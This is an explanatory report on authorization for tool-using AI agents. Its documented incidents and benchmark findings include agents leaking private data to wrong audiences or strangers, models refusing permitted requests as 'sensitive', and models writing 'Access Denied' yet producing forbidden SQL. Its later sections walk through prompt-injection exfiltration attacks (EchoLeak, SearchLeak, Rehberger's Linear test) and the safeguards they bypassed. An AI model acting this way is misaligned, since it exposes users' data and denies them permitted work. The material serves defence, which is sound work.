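The problem is harder to spot with agents than with the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who lets an agent summarize invoices. The agent hands part of the work to a finance agent but does not pass on the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment system accepts its instructions. A similar gap can exist within a single MCP server. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that the tools on a server may all run with the server's privileges, without a separate check for each tool.

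Companies still use stored credentials for understandable reasons. Maria may not have an account in the compliance database, and a report that runs overnight has no user to sign in. If a service account is unavoidable, the company should give it as little access as the job allows and add another check between the agent and the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credential, so the agent never has it. This also helps protect against credential theft, which caused serious problems when attackers stole the stored tokens of Salesloft's Drift chat agent.

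Delegated access is the better default because each source can apply its own rules to the right person. But it covers only what Maria may read. If the agent posts the answer in a shared channel, delegated access doesn't control who else sees it.

### When the user may see only part of the answer

Delegated access can also produce incomplete answers. Ahmed gives the example of a user, Maria, who asks which customers with overdue invoices also have unresolved support cases. If she is allowed to read all the invoices but only her region's support cases, the query will run but return only customers from her region. The list will look like a full answer to her question about all customers.

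Ahmed would let the agent refuse, explain what is missing or ask for a narrower question, but not drop the forbidden part silently.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests this problem with 72 tasks about company purchases, compliance audits and security incidents. In one task, an analyst asks whether a purchase should go ahead, given the target company's liabilities. The documents open to the analyst support proceeding with caution. A restricted memo describes an uninsured liability, and anyone who had read it would stop the purchase. An agent that obeys every access rule could therefore recommend a bad deal.

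In 58 of the tasks, the user could not access important evidence. A simple program that answered from the visible documents presented its answer as complete in all 58, while two programs that reported the gap never did. Those results follow from how Tallam wrote the programs, so the trials with language models are more informative. In the 21 tasks about company purchases where evidence was inaccessible, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, presented an incomplete answer as complete once. Claude Opus never did, but the smaller Claude Haiku often did.

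Each set of documents given to the models included a tracker, and the one in the purchase example had a note that restricted material was missing. Most databases would not include such a note. A database that filters rows by user returns fewer rows with no sign that anything is missing, so the software around the model has to add a notice.

That notice is hard to word. Tallam's ideal report names the missing area and the conclusions it affects, which helps the analyst decide whom to ask. But Ahmed points out that even "I was unable to retrieve ticketing data" reveals that such data exists. This hardly matters for support tickets, since everyone at the company knows the support system exists. It would matter a great deal if the agent told Maria that it could not open the sanctions investigation into Acme. For sensitive stores, a company could attach the same general notice to every answer,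 saying that it covers only data the user may see. Maria would then learn less about what her answer is missing, but the notice would also reveal less to someone trying to discover confidential data.

### Searching copied data

An index of copied documents creates a confused deputy problem, because the account used to copy them could usually read far more than any one user can. Searching the index doesn't correct this, since the search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a confidential memo may match best.

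Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested permission checks on 300 artificial documents from finance, engineering and legal departments. In each of 300 queries, a user from one department asked for another department's documents. Without a permission check, 98 to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with a check, none did. The rate without a check is so high partly because the queries asked for forbidden material. In a separate test, where documents from different departments closely resembled one another, 52% of queries leaked forbidden material.

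The rule they enforce is short. For a user u and a query q, the system may return a document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. Software attaches the owner's details to each document when it enters the index, and the search compares them with the user's. The check added about 19 milliseconds, which nobody would notice next to a model that takes seconds to answer. It also held up against 90 queries that tried to talk the system into ignoring its rules, because the forbidden passages never reached the model.

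Filtering after the search causes a different failure. If the software fetches a fixed number of the nearest passages and then discards the forbidden ones, all of the fetched passages may come from other departments' documents. In Arceo and Narsing's test, this method found all of the relevant passages in an index of 100, but only 0.2% of them in an index of 50,000. The user would get little or nothing back and might conclude that the company had no such document. The filter should therefore run as part of the search. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes another option, a separate index for each group of users with the same permissions.

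All of this depends on the copied permissions being up to date. Copying a changed record can be quick. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) reports an average delay of 0.9 seconds in a small test, with software that checked for new data every two seconds. Permissions are harder to keep current. When Tom leaves the compliance team, an administrator removes him from a group, but the documents he could read don't change. A crawl that looks only for changed documents will miss this, as Microsoft's incremental crawls did before the company began updating permissions more often.

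Agents can also read more data during a delay than people can. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that if a permission expires only after a set time, the possible damage grows with the agent's speed. Suppose Tom's old access lasts for another hour. He could read 60 documents at one a minute, while an agent reading ten a second could read 36,000. The paper proposes limiting the number of operations instead. If the agent has to renew its permission after every 50 documents, it can read at most 50 with outdated access, however fast it works.

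*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) goes further and checks the permission at the moment of use. Each grant carries a version number, and once an administrator withdraws that version, the software accepts no new operation under it. A company with a copied index could similarly use the copied permissions for a first selection, then check the source system's current permissions for the few passages it is about to give the model. The extra calls for every question seem justified for compliance records, but probably not for non-sensitive material such as a canteen menu.

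### One policy check in front of every source

A company that runs live queries across several databases can put the main permission check in the query engine. Starburst's engine checks each query before the source does, and the company's security chief, Paras Malhotra, told Help Net Security that it applies the same rules to people and programs. If the engine signs in to the source with a service account, the source's own check adds little, because only the engine's rules then stop Maria from seeing the investigation.

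Starburst's assistant, AIDA, turns plain-language questions into SQL. It shows the model only data that the user is already allowed to see, and restricts each session to one "data product", a defined set of data on a subject. The model does not influence the permission checks. Ahmed also recommends keeping the two separate, because otherwise any change to a prompt could create a security fault.

Outside agents can connect to Starburst over MCP. Malhotra treats each one as a service account with a documented purpose, an accountable owner, access to particular data products and, where possible, short-lived credentials. This limits the damage a faulty agent can do, but does not by itself distinguish between the people who use it. If Maria and Tom share an agent that is allowed to read investigations, the engine will let it fetch an investigation for either of them, even if only one is allowed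 to see it. To prevent this, the company would have to pass on the user's identity as well, or limit the agent to data that both are allowed to see.

Starburst sells this engine, and Malhotra gave no test results. But a buyer can easily test whether the engine rejects a query for a forbidden table, so the main argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. The bigger weakness, which Malhotra concedes, is that the rules apply only to queries that go through the engine. If Maria still has an old password for the compliance database, or her agent has another connector directly to it, Starburst's rules have no effect. To prevent this, a company would have to withdraw direct logins or keep equivalent rules in every source, and both are laborious with dozens of sources.

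### Language models as gatekeepers

Writing and updating access rules takes a lot of work, so some researchers have tried giving a language model a description of each role and letting it decide what each role may access. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which wizards, clerics and other characters may each use only certain spells. The spells stood in for confidential documents. One model checked both the user's question and the draft answer for 389 queries, 261 of which it should have blocked.

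The best version made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a conventional filter that matched roles to labels. The best version's precision and recall imply that it let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden queries and blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones. The conventional filter let through about five forbidden queries. Even that count probably overstates the filter's weakness, because the model that wrote the answers already knew some of the spells from its training, and a filter on documents can't stop a model from using what it already knows. A company's unpublished contracts would not usually be in a model's training data.

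For a gate, the 9% of forbidden requests that got through matters more than the 85% accuracy. If an agent handled a million queries a month and one in a hundred asked for something the user may not see, this gate would let through about 900 forbidden requests a month. People can also rephrase a refused request, and if each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, someone who tried ten wordings would get through 61% of the time. A conventional rule gives the same result for the same table however the user words the question, and an administrator can find and correct the rule when it is wrong.

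Language models enforce access rules less reliably when the rules are longer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested models on database questions, giving them the access policy for the user's role. In one setup, a model wrote the SQL and a second model checked it against the policy. The pair wrongly permitted 5.5% of queries with short policies of about 2,700 characters, and 33% with long ones of about 22,700 characters. The paper's precision and recall figures suggest that these are percentages of all queries, including the ones the policy allowed. If so, the checker passed more than half of the forbidden queries under the long policies. Some models also wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query.

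These were small or older models. Newer ones are much more capable but still enforce permissions poorly. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents broad access to a simulated company and tested each request on two versions of its records, one where the request was allowed and one where it was not. An agent passed only if it completed the work in the first version and left protected data alone in the second. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 59.3%.

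Gemini completed 92% of the permitted work and never carried out a forbidden action, but it read protected records in 34% of the forbidden cases before refusing. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely read protected records too early, but it refused 32% of the permitted requests. Across all 11 model configurations, 78% of the violations were premature reads, and most of these happened at the agent's first step.

Zhao and Lin selected tasks partly because models found them hard, so agents would probably do better in ordinary work. On a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, a checklist of about sixty words that named the conditions to confirm raised the success rates of all four models tested from between 31% and 86% to at least 97%. But whoever writes the checklist has to know which conditions apply, and a company that knows this can usually put the same conditions into its access rules. With delegated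 access, many of the early reads would also have failed harmlessly at the source.

An enforced permission check does not stop models from failing to carry out allowed requests. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar paired test on ten models in April and May 2026. The models got both halves of a pair right 5.8% of the time when they had no information about permissions, and 49% when the prompt listed what the user could do and who had written each document. Adding a check that blocked every forbidden call raised this only to 63%, because the models often failed to carry out requests that were allowed. In 22% of the 500 such failures that Siu and colleagues examined, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, with remarks such as "this is HR data", and did not refer to the user's permissions.

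## A private bank report posted in a company's Slack

The checks in Ahmed's experiment and in Starburst's query engine control which records an agent may fetch, but not where the agent puts them afterwards. In October 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, said that an agent he had allowed to read his bank accounts had posted his balances to his colleagues.

### What the agent did

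*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a story from a Business Insider article about Mac, a user of SpaceXAI's agent product Grok Bot. Mac set up one agent as a personal "CFO" to report on his finances each month, and gave it read-only access to his bank accounts. He told it to send the reports only to him, in a group chat with his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in his company's Slack, in a channel called "Exec-team".

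The report gave Mac's own bank balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. It appeared under his name, according to his posts on X, which Tangermann (2026) quotes in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*. Mac's head of product messaged him, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance. When Mac confronted the bot, it replied "That's on me" and said it would delete the message if it was still up. Mac then disconnected Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services.

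The report reached Slack without an attacker, a stolen password or an instruction hidden in the data. The bank connection returned the balances because Mac had approved it, and Slack accepted the message because Mac may post in that channel. Each step was permitted, but together they exposed private data, and neither system had enough information to detect this.

### Connections shared between agents

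The agent had probably confused two groups with similar names. Agents make comparable errors when they match customers across databases, but those errors produce a wrong total, while this one sent the report to the wrong people.

Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and Heaton explains that all of his agents used the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) adds that they shared one cloud computer. The bank connection was read-only, but the finance agent could read from the bank and write to Slack. Without access to Slack, it could have made the same mistake harmlessly.

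Sharing connections multiplies the routes that data can take. Suppose someone has five agents, each with one source it can read and one place where it can post. With separate connections, there are five routes, all chosen by the owner. If the agents pool their connections, data from any source can reach any destination, which makes 25 routes, including 20 the owner never intended.

Products are adding more such routes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026) describes two features announced on September 30, shortly before the leak: access to bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and bots that team members can share. It is unclear whether Mac used either.

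Separate connections for each agent would have prevented the leak, and so would a fixed destination. If the software lets the finance agent post to only one chat, identified by an internal number rather than by name, the model can't choose another. Mac's instruction to report only to him was just part of the model's input, and no software enforced it.

An agent can also move data the other way, from a work mailbox into a private chat. Heaton says that Microsoft 365 by default lets employees give an outside app access to their own mailbox without an administrator's approval. A company can limit them to approving low-risk permissions for apps from verified publishers, and send all other requests to a named person. Heaton, whose consultancy sells reviews of such settings, advises against a complete ban because people would then forward work email to private accounts. That seems right, but requiring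 an administrator's approval might not have prevented the bank report leak, since a chief executive who asks to connect an agent to Slack will probably get permission.

### What one incident can show

Mac's story shows that an agent can leak private data in ordinary use, without any attack. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people run similar agents without trouble, or how many had a similar leak and kept quiet. The cause is less certain than the leak, which Mac's colleagues saw. The explanation about shared connections appears to rest on Mac's own account, and the bot's apology is poor evidence because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an error without any record of what caused it.

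A second self-reported case involved a different company's agent, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to Grok Bot. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it. Unlike Mac's agent, Muse gave the information to the right person, since a buyer who collects a keyboard needs an address at some point, but Robb had not consented to sharing his.

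### Permission to fetch and permission to show

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes the general fault. Software checks permission when an agent fetches data, but doesn't check whether the people who will see the output are allowed to see it. Kolhe's example comes from a paper by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards. A chief financial officer (CFO) puts an agent in a Slack channel under the CFO's own login, and a junior analyst asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent opens the budget, the compensation plans and the executives' salary schedules, all of which the CFO may read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the channel.

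This example contains two faults. The first is that the agent acts as a confused deputy for the analyst, which delegated access would prevent. The second is that the agent answers in a channel the analyst can read. If the finance chief asks the same question there, delegated access works as intended and the analyst still learns the salary. Mac's case has the second fault. He was entitled to see his own bank balance, so no check on his identity could have stopped the report.

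OAuth tokens don't solve this problem either. A token can name an "audience", but in OAuth the word means the server that should accept the token, not the people who read the result.

Kolhe's remedy is to work out, before the agent fetches anything, what everyone in the audience is allowed to read. Kolhe has a commercial interest in this remedy, as the leader of product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions. But Microsoft researchers had argued for the same rule the year before.

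### The participant-aware rule

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an assistant should use an item only if every person involved in the interaction may read it. For an audience A, the assistant may use a document d only if

P(u, d) = permit for every person u in A,

where P is the access policy. If R(u) is the set of documents that person u may read, the assistant can draw only on what all these sets have in common:

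R(u₁) ∩ R(u₂) ∩ … ∩ R(uₙ).

Suppose a company has three documents and three employees with these permissions:

| Document | Lena, finance chief | Maria, account manager | Tom, compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | May read | May read | May read |
| Acme's orders | May read | May read | May not read |
| Acme's sanctions investigation | May read | May not read | May read |

Lena asks her agent why Acme's orders are on hold. In a private chat, the agent may use all three documents and can tell her about the investigation. If Maria is also in the chat, it may use only the price list and the orders. If Tom is there instead of Maria, it may use only the price list and the investigation. With all three people present, it may use only the price list, which doesn't answer the question. If the system had checked only Lena's permissions, it would have allowed all three documents in every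 chat, and Maria would have learned of the investigation.

Bhatt and colleagues want this check to run before the model receives any text, because a filter on the finished answer can miss a disguised disclosure. In their example, a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant propose a meeting on May 7, a date that encodes confidential revenue of $7 million. A filter that looks for sums of money would let that reply through.

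The rule has an exception for consent. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, and the assistant finds a useful document that Bob isn't allowed to read. The assistant may use the document if Alice explicitly agrees. An assistant that sends email without her review must leave the document out. Companies need this exception for outside email, because a customer usually has no permission to read anything in their systems. Without it, a renewal letter couldn't mention the customer's own contract. Alice should know which document she is agreeing to share, because the finished draft may show only a harmless-looking date and not where it came from.

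In Mac's case, a check made when the agent fetched the balances would have passed, because the intended audience was Mac alone. The audience changed when the agent chose the wrong channel. To catch this, the software would have had to track which items went into the report and check them again before posting, this time against the members of "Exec-team". None of Mac's colleagues had permission to read his bank accounts, so the second check would have blocked the post.

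### Models trained on company data

Companies can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own documents. The model then absorbs some of the content, which a search filter can't block. A model trained on personnel files might paraphrase a confidential pay policy to an employee who doesn't have access to those files. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply their rule to the whole model, so a person may use it only if they may read every document used in the fine-tuning.

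This forces a company to choose between more users and more documents. In the example, it could train a model for all three employees on the price list, for Lena and Maria on the price list and the orders, or for Lena alone on everything. One way to compare these options is to count the pairs of people and documents that each covers. The counts are 3 × 1 = 3, 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the model for two people covers the most. A model for Lena and Tom, trained on the price list and the investigation, would also cover four pairs.

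Finding the best combination is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues propose a shortcut. For each existing access list, the software collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the most pairs. Microsoft uses an initial version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product that fine-tunes models on a company's own data.

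When several people use an assistant together, each of them must have permission to use the model and to see every document it retrieves. If one of them is an outsider, the assistant may have to use a general model not trained on company data. If Maria later loses access to the orders, she must also lose access to the model trained on them. If the company restricts a document to fewer people, it must withdraw any model trained on it from everyone who lost access, or train another model without that document.

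### Who will read the post

To apply the rule in Slack, software must check who is in the channel when it posts. A list made in the morning will miss someone who joined at noon. The software also has to match each member to an account in the system that supplied the data, and treat anyone it can't match as having no permission. A bank, for instance, has no record of which of a customer's colleagues may see the customer's balance.

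Even an accurate list leaves out later readers, because someone who joins a channel next month can often read its old messages. If any employee may join, the only safe assumption is that the whole company will read the post. The agent could instead post a link to the record, so the source system checks each reader's permission when they open it.

Software can also read what an agent posts. Kolhe describes a flaw that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in Anthropic's Slack connector in 2025. An attacker could trick an agent into posting a web address that contained confidential data. Slack's software would then fetch the address to create a preview, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Checking the channel's members would not have caught this leak, because the server was not a member. Anthropic archived the connector instead of patching it.

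### Large groups with little in common

The rule can leave a large group with almost no documents in common. Suppose each person may read an independently chosen 90% of a company's documents. Three people then have 73% of the documents in common (0.9³), ten have 35%, and fifty have 0.5%. Real permissions overlap much more, because companies usually grant them to whole departments, and fifty colleagues with identical access would lose nothing. But the group can never have more in common than its most restricted member may read, so adding one contractor to the channel can make the agent nearly useless there.

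People would soon find ways around such an agent. Lena could ask her question in private and paste the answer into the channel, where no check would apply. An administrator could give everyone wider permissions until the agent became useful again. A better agent would post what everyone in the channel may read and send the rest to Lena privately.

### When permitted facts reveal a forbidden one

The participant-aware rule checks each document separately, but several harmless documents can together reveal a secret. Database researchers call this the inference problem. Suppose all managers may read the following items, while individual salaries are confidential:

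| Source | Item |
|---|---|
| Finance database | The support team's pay for June was $42,000, for eight people |
| Finance database | The support team's pay for July was $48,500, for nine people |
| Slack announcement | Ravi joined the support team on July 1 |

If nobody else's pay changed, Ravi earns $48,500 − $42,000 = $6,500 a month. Every item passes the check for any audience of managers. The disclosure could happen without bad intentions if a manager asked why the support team's costs rose in July and an agent with access to both systems answered that Ravi had joined at $6,500 a month. A person could work this out too, but would have to think of comparing the figures and look in two places.

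A common safeguard is to release totals only for groups above a minimum size, such as five people. That fails here because the totals cover eight and nine people, and the difference between them is Ravi's salary. Rounding each total to the nearest $5,000 would help. The totals would become $40,000 and $50,000, and Ravi's pay could be anything from about $5,000 to $15,000. But managers would have less precise figures for their budgets.

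No company can check every combination of facts in advance. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and someone can collect the pieces over several days or get some from a colleague. It is more practical to start with the few facts that must stay secret, such as salaries or a planned takeover, and look for ordinary records that would reveal them. In Ravi's case, the company could restrict the monthly totals to people who may already see salaries. The participant-aware rule would then keep those totals out of any channel that includes other managers.

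## EchoLeak: how an outside email could draw out a company's internal data

In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an outsider take a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. The attack required the employee to keep using Copilot, but not to open the email or click on anything.

### Discovery, severity and repair

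Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the team reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to the GCVE database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), both rated the attack as easy and the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also included effects beyond Copilot and a small risk of altered data.

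No customer is known to have lost data this way. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Outsiders cannot verify much of this themselves, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

### From the inbox to a stranger's server

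The attack crossed several boundaries in turn. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim Labs' own account, which in outline runs as follows:

1. A stranger's email arrives in an employee's mailbox. Copilot can now search it along with the employee's other mail and the company's internal files.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something unrelated, such as parental leave. The search returns passages that match the question, and one of them comes from the stranger's email.
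3. The model receives that passage together with internal material and takes the stranger's text as an instruction. It puts confidential data into a web address and includes the address in its answer.
4. The address belongs to an image. The employee's browser loads images without asking, and the request for this one carries the data to the stranger's server.

The permission check in the second step worked correctly. Employees may read their own mail and the internal files they have access to, so delegated access and an up-to-date access control list would not have helped. Copilot was again a confused deputy, this time acting for someone with no account at the company.

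A stranger can't know what the employee will ask, but the search matches individual passages, so one long email can match questions on several subjects. Aim Labs' test email turned up in answers on various everyday topics.

The attack could take only what was in the model's context at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the company. One answer would not have exposed a whole mailbox, but the attacker would have had another chance to take data each time a question led Copilot to retrieve the email.

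### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A language model processes the developer's rules, the employee's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can mark where each part begins, and training can teach a model to give some parts more weight. But the model can't summarize the email without being influenced by it, and nothing guarantees that it will only take facts from the email and not follow instructions in it.

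The software developer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the program's own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers can make a model less likely to follow instructions in planted text, but nobody knows how to prevent it every time.

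### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and had several safeguards in place. Aim Labs got past all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Stop messages that contain instructions for the AI before they reach the model | The email looked like ordinary business mail |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | It didn't cover every format a link can have |
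| List of approved image sites | Stop the browser from loading images from anywhere else | A Microsoft service on the list passed requests on to other sites |
| References to sources | Show the user which documents an answer draws on | The model left the email out |

The first three safeguards checked a message's wording, a link's format and an image's domain. None of them checked whether text from outside the company was directing what happened to its internal data.

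Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text and keeping it apart from internal documents, filtering the model's input and output, and shortening the list of approved image sites. They would also tell the model never to follow instructions in marked text. That should help, but it again relies on the model to obey the right instruction.

Willison is sceptical of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep sending new emails, just as a user can keep rephrasing a request that a language model has refused.

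### Two safe connectors and an unsafe pair

Willison's article, published five days after the disclosure of EchoLeak, lists 14 earlier cases of the same problem in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. An attacker can steal data from an agent, he argues, when the agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

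Copilot could read internal files and mail from strangers, and its answers could load images. Removing any one of these three abilities would have stopped the theft.

An agent with several connectors can have the full combination even when no single connector does. Suppose a company gives an agent read-only connectors to a web search service and to a contracts database that only the company's staff can edit.

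| Connectors in use | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts database | Yes | No | No |
| Web search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With only the database, the agent can show contracts only to the person who asked. With only web search, a hostile page can mislead the agent, but the agent has nothing confidential to leak except the question itself. With both, the page can get the agent to look up contract prices and put them in its next search query, which, like every query, goes to a server that someone else runs.

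A company that reviews its connectors one at a time would approve both of these. Ten connectors form 45 pairs to review, and the review can go out of date if a connector later gains new tools. Some connectors also meet several of the conditions by themselves. A mailbox holds private data and text from outsiders, so a mailbox connector that can also send mail meets all of the conditions.

Johann Rehberger, who also found the flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector, demonstrated the problem in 2025 with ChatGPT's research agent, which can work unsupervised for ten minutes or more. OpenAI accepted custom connectors for the agent only if they offered exactly two tools, one to search and one to fetch, so it couldn't change or delete anything through them. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a test that connected the agent to Linear,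 a work-tracking application, and to a server he built to record whatever it received.

Rehberger asked ChatGPT for a table of all open issues. Some Linear tickets contained planted instructions, and others held details of a service and its login credentials. ChatGPT collected the details and credentials from several tickets and sent them to the other server in a single search query. The search tool was read-only in that it changed no records, but whoever runs the server receives the text of each search.

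An old ticket also affected the run by accident. It contained an instruction that Rehberger had written months earlier to test a different company's agent, and ChatGPT began looking for a Slack tool to post a message. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could also use information from connectors to inform its web searches, so data can move between sources even without planted text. Rehberger advises against connecting a sensitive source and an untrusted one in the same research task.

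### SearchLeak and other flaws in 2026

A year after EchoLeak, Copilot had a similar weakness. *SearchLeak*, published on June 15, 2026 by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Unlike EchoLeak, it required an employee to click a link sent by the attacker. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft site and contained text that reached Copilot as if the employee had typed it. Copilot then searched the employee's mail, calendar and files, and put what it found into the address of an image.

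Two more safeguards failed. Microsoft's software neutralized images only after an answer was finished, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still appearing. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but these included Bing, which had a service that fetched pages from any address in a request. Even a leaked email subject line could help an attacker break into an account, because subject lines often include security codes.

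Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled it critical but gave it a score of only 6.5, compared with 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database.

In both attacks, data left through an image request that a trusted Microsoft service passed on. EchoLeak used a Teams service, and SearchLeak used one from Bing. Bing's domain was already on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025. Closing one route had left a similar one open, which is a good reason to control the flow of data itself.

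Two flaws disclosed in August 2026 affected assistants that access data in other companies' clouds. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes one of them, in which one click on a link could make the consumer version of Copilot read a user's connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar and send the results to an outside server. Google's systems would not have blocked this, because the user had authorized Copilot to read those accounts. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches more than eight months later. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

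The other flaw was in Rovo, the software company Atlassian's assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Rovo could read from Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace as well as Atlassian's own applications, and Atlassian's catalogue has connectors for more than 50 platforms. Each additional connector would have increased the data that a single click could expose. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

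### Planning before reading

Some remedies limit what can happen if a model obeys planted text. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools, but never reads text from outsiders. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any data. Suppose Maria asks her agent to send Birch's contract to the address that Birch gave in its last email. The program might look like this:

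```python
email    = find_latest_email(sender="Birch")
address  = quarantined_model("Which address does Birch give?", email)
contract = get_contract(customer="Birch")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

Planted text in the email can't add a step, because the program is already written when the quarantined model reads the email. But the text can change the value of `address`, and the program would then send the contract to a stranger. Willison's original design doesn't prevent this.

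CaMeL addresses this by attaching a tag to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separate software called an interpreter runs the program and stores each result with its tag. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code, rather than the language model, checks the call, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies it. In the example, the tag on `address` would record that it came from an email, and the tag on `contract` would record who may read it. A policy could then allow the contract to be sent only to Birch's addresses in Salesforce.

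### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft researchers developed a related system called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts: whether its source is trusted, and which people may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read the result. For trust values t₁ and t₂ and sets of permitted readers R₁ and R₂, the combined label is

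(t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

The second part works like the participant-aware rule for shared chats. Applied to EchoLeak, the labels might be:

| Data | Trusted source? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | No | Maria, the stranger |
| Internal sales forecast | Yes | Maria, Lena |
| Text the model writes from both | No | Maria |

FIDES checks two rules before a tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if it is based on trusted data, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. A request that sent the forecast to the stranger's server would break both rules.

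If the planning model read the stranger's email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and FIDES would block most useful actions. So FIDES puts the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Data that wouldn't change the label stays visible. The planner can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no when asking whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker may be able to falsify that answer, but can hardly fit an instruction into it.

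FIDES would not have stopped EchoLeak by default. Its standard form checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, but EchoLeak's data left through an image in an answer. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can also check answers. A company would have to turn on that check or prevent answers from loading external content.

Neither system guarantees that an answer is right. An email could still make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. The policies can keep that summary from going to the wrong person, but they can't verify its accuracy.

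### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a basic agent carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers knew which data fields the benchmark's attacks used and marked all of them as untrusted. A company would have to label its fields without knowing where an attack will come from.

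The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed with no attack under way:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
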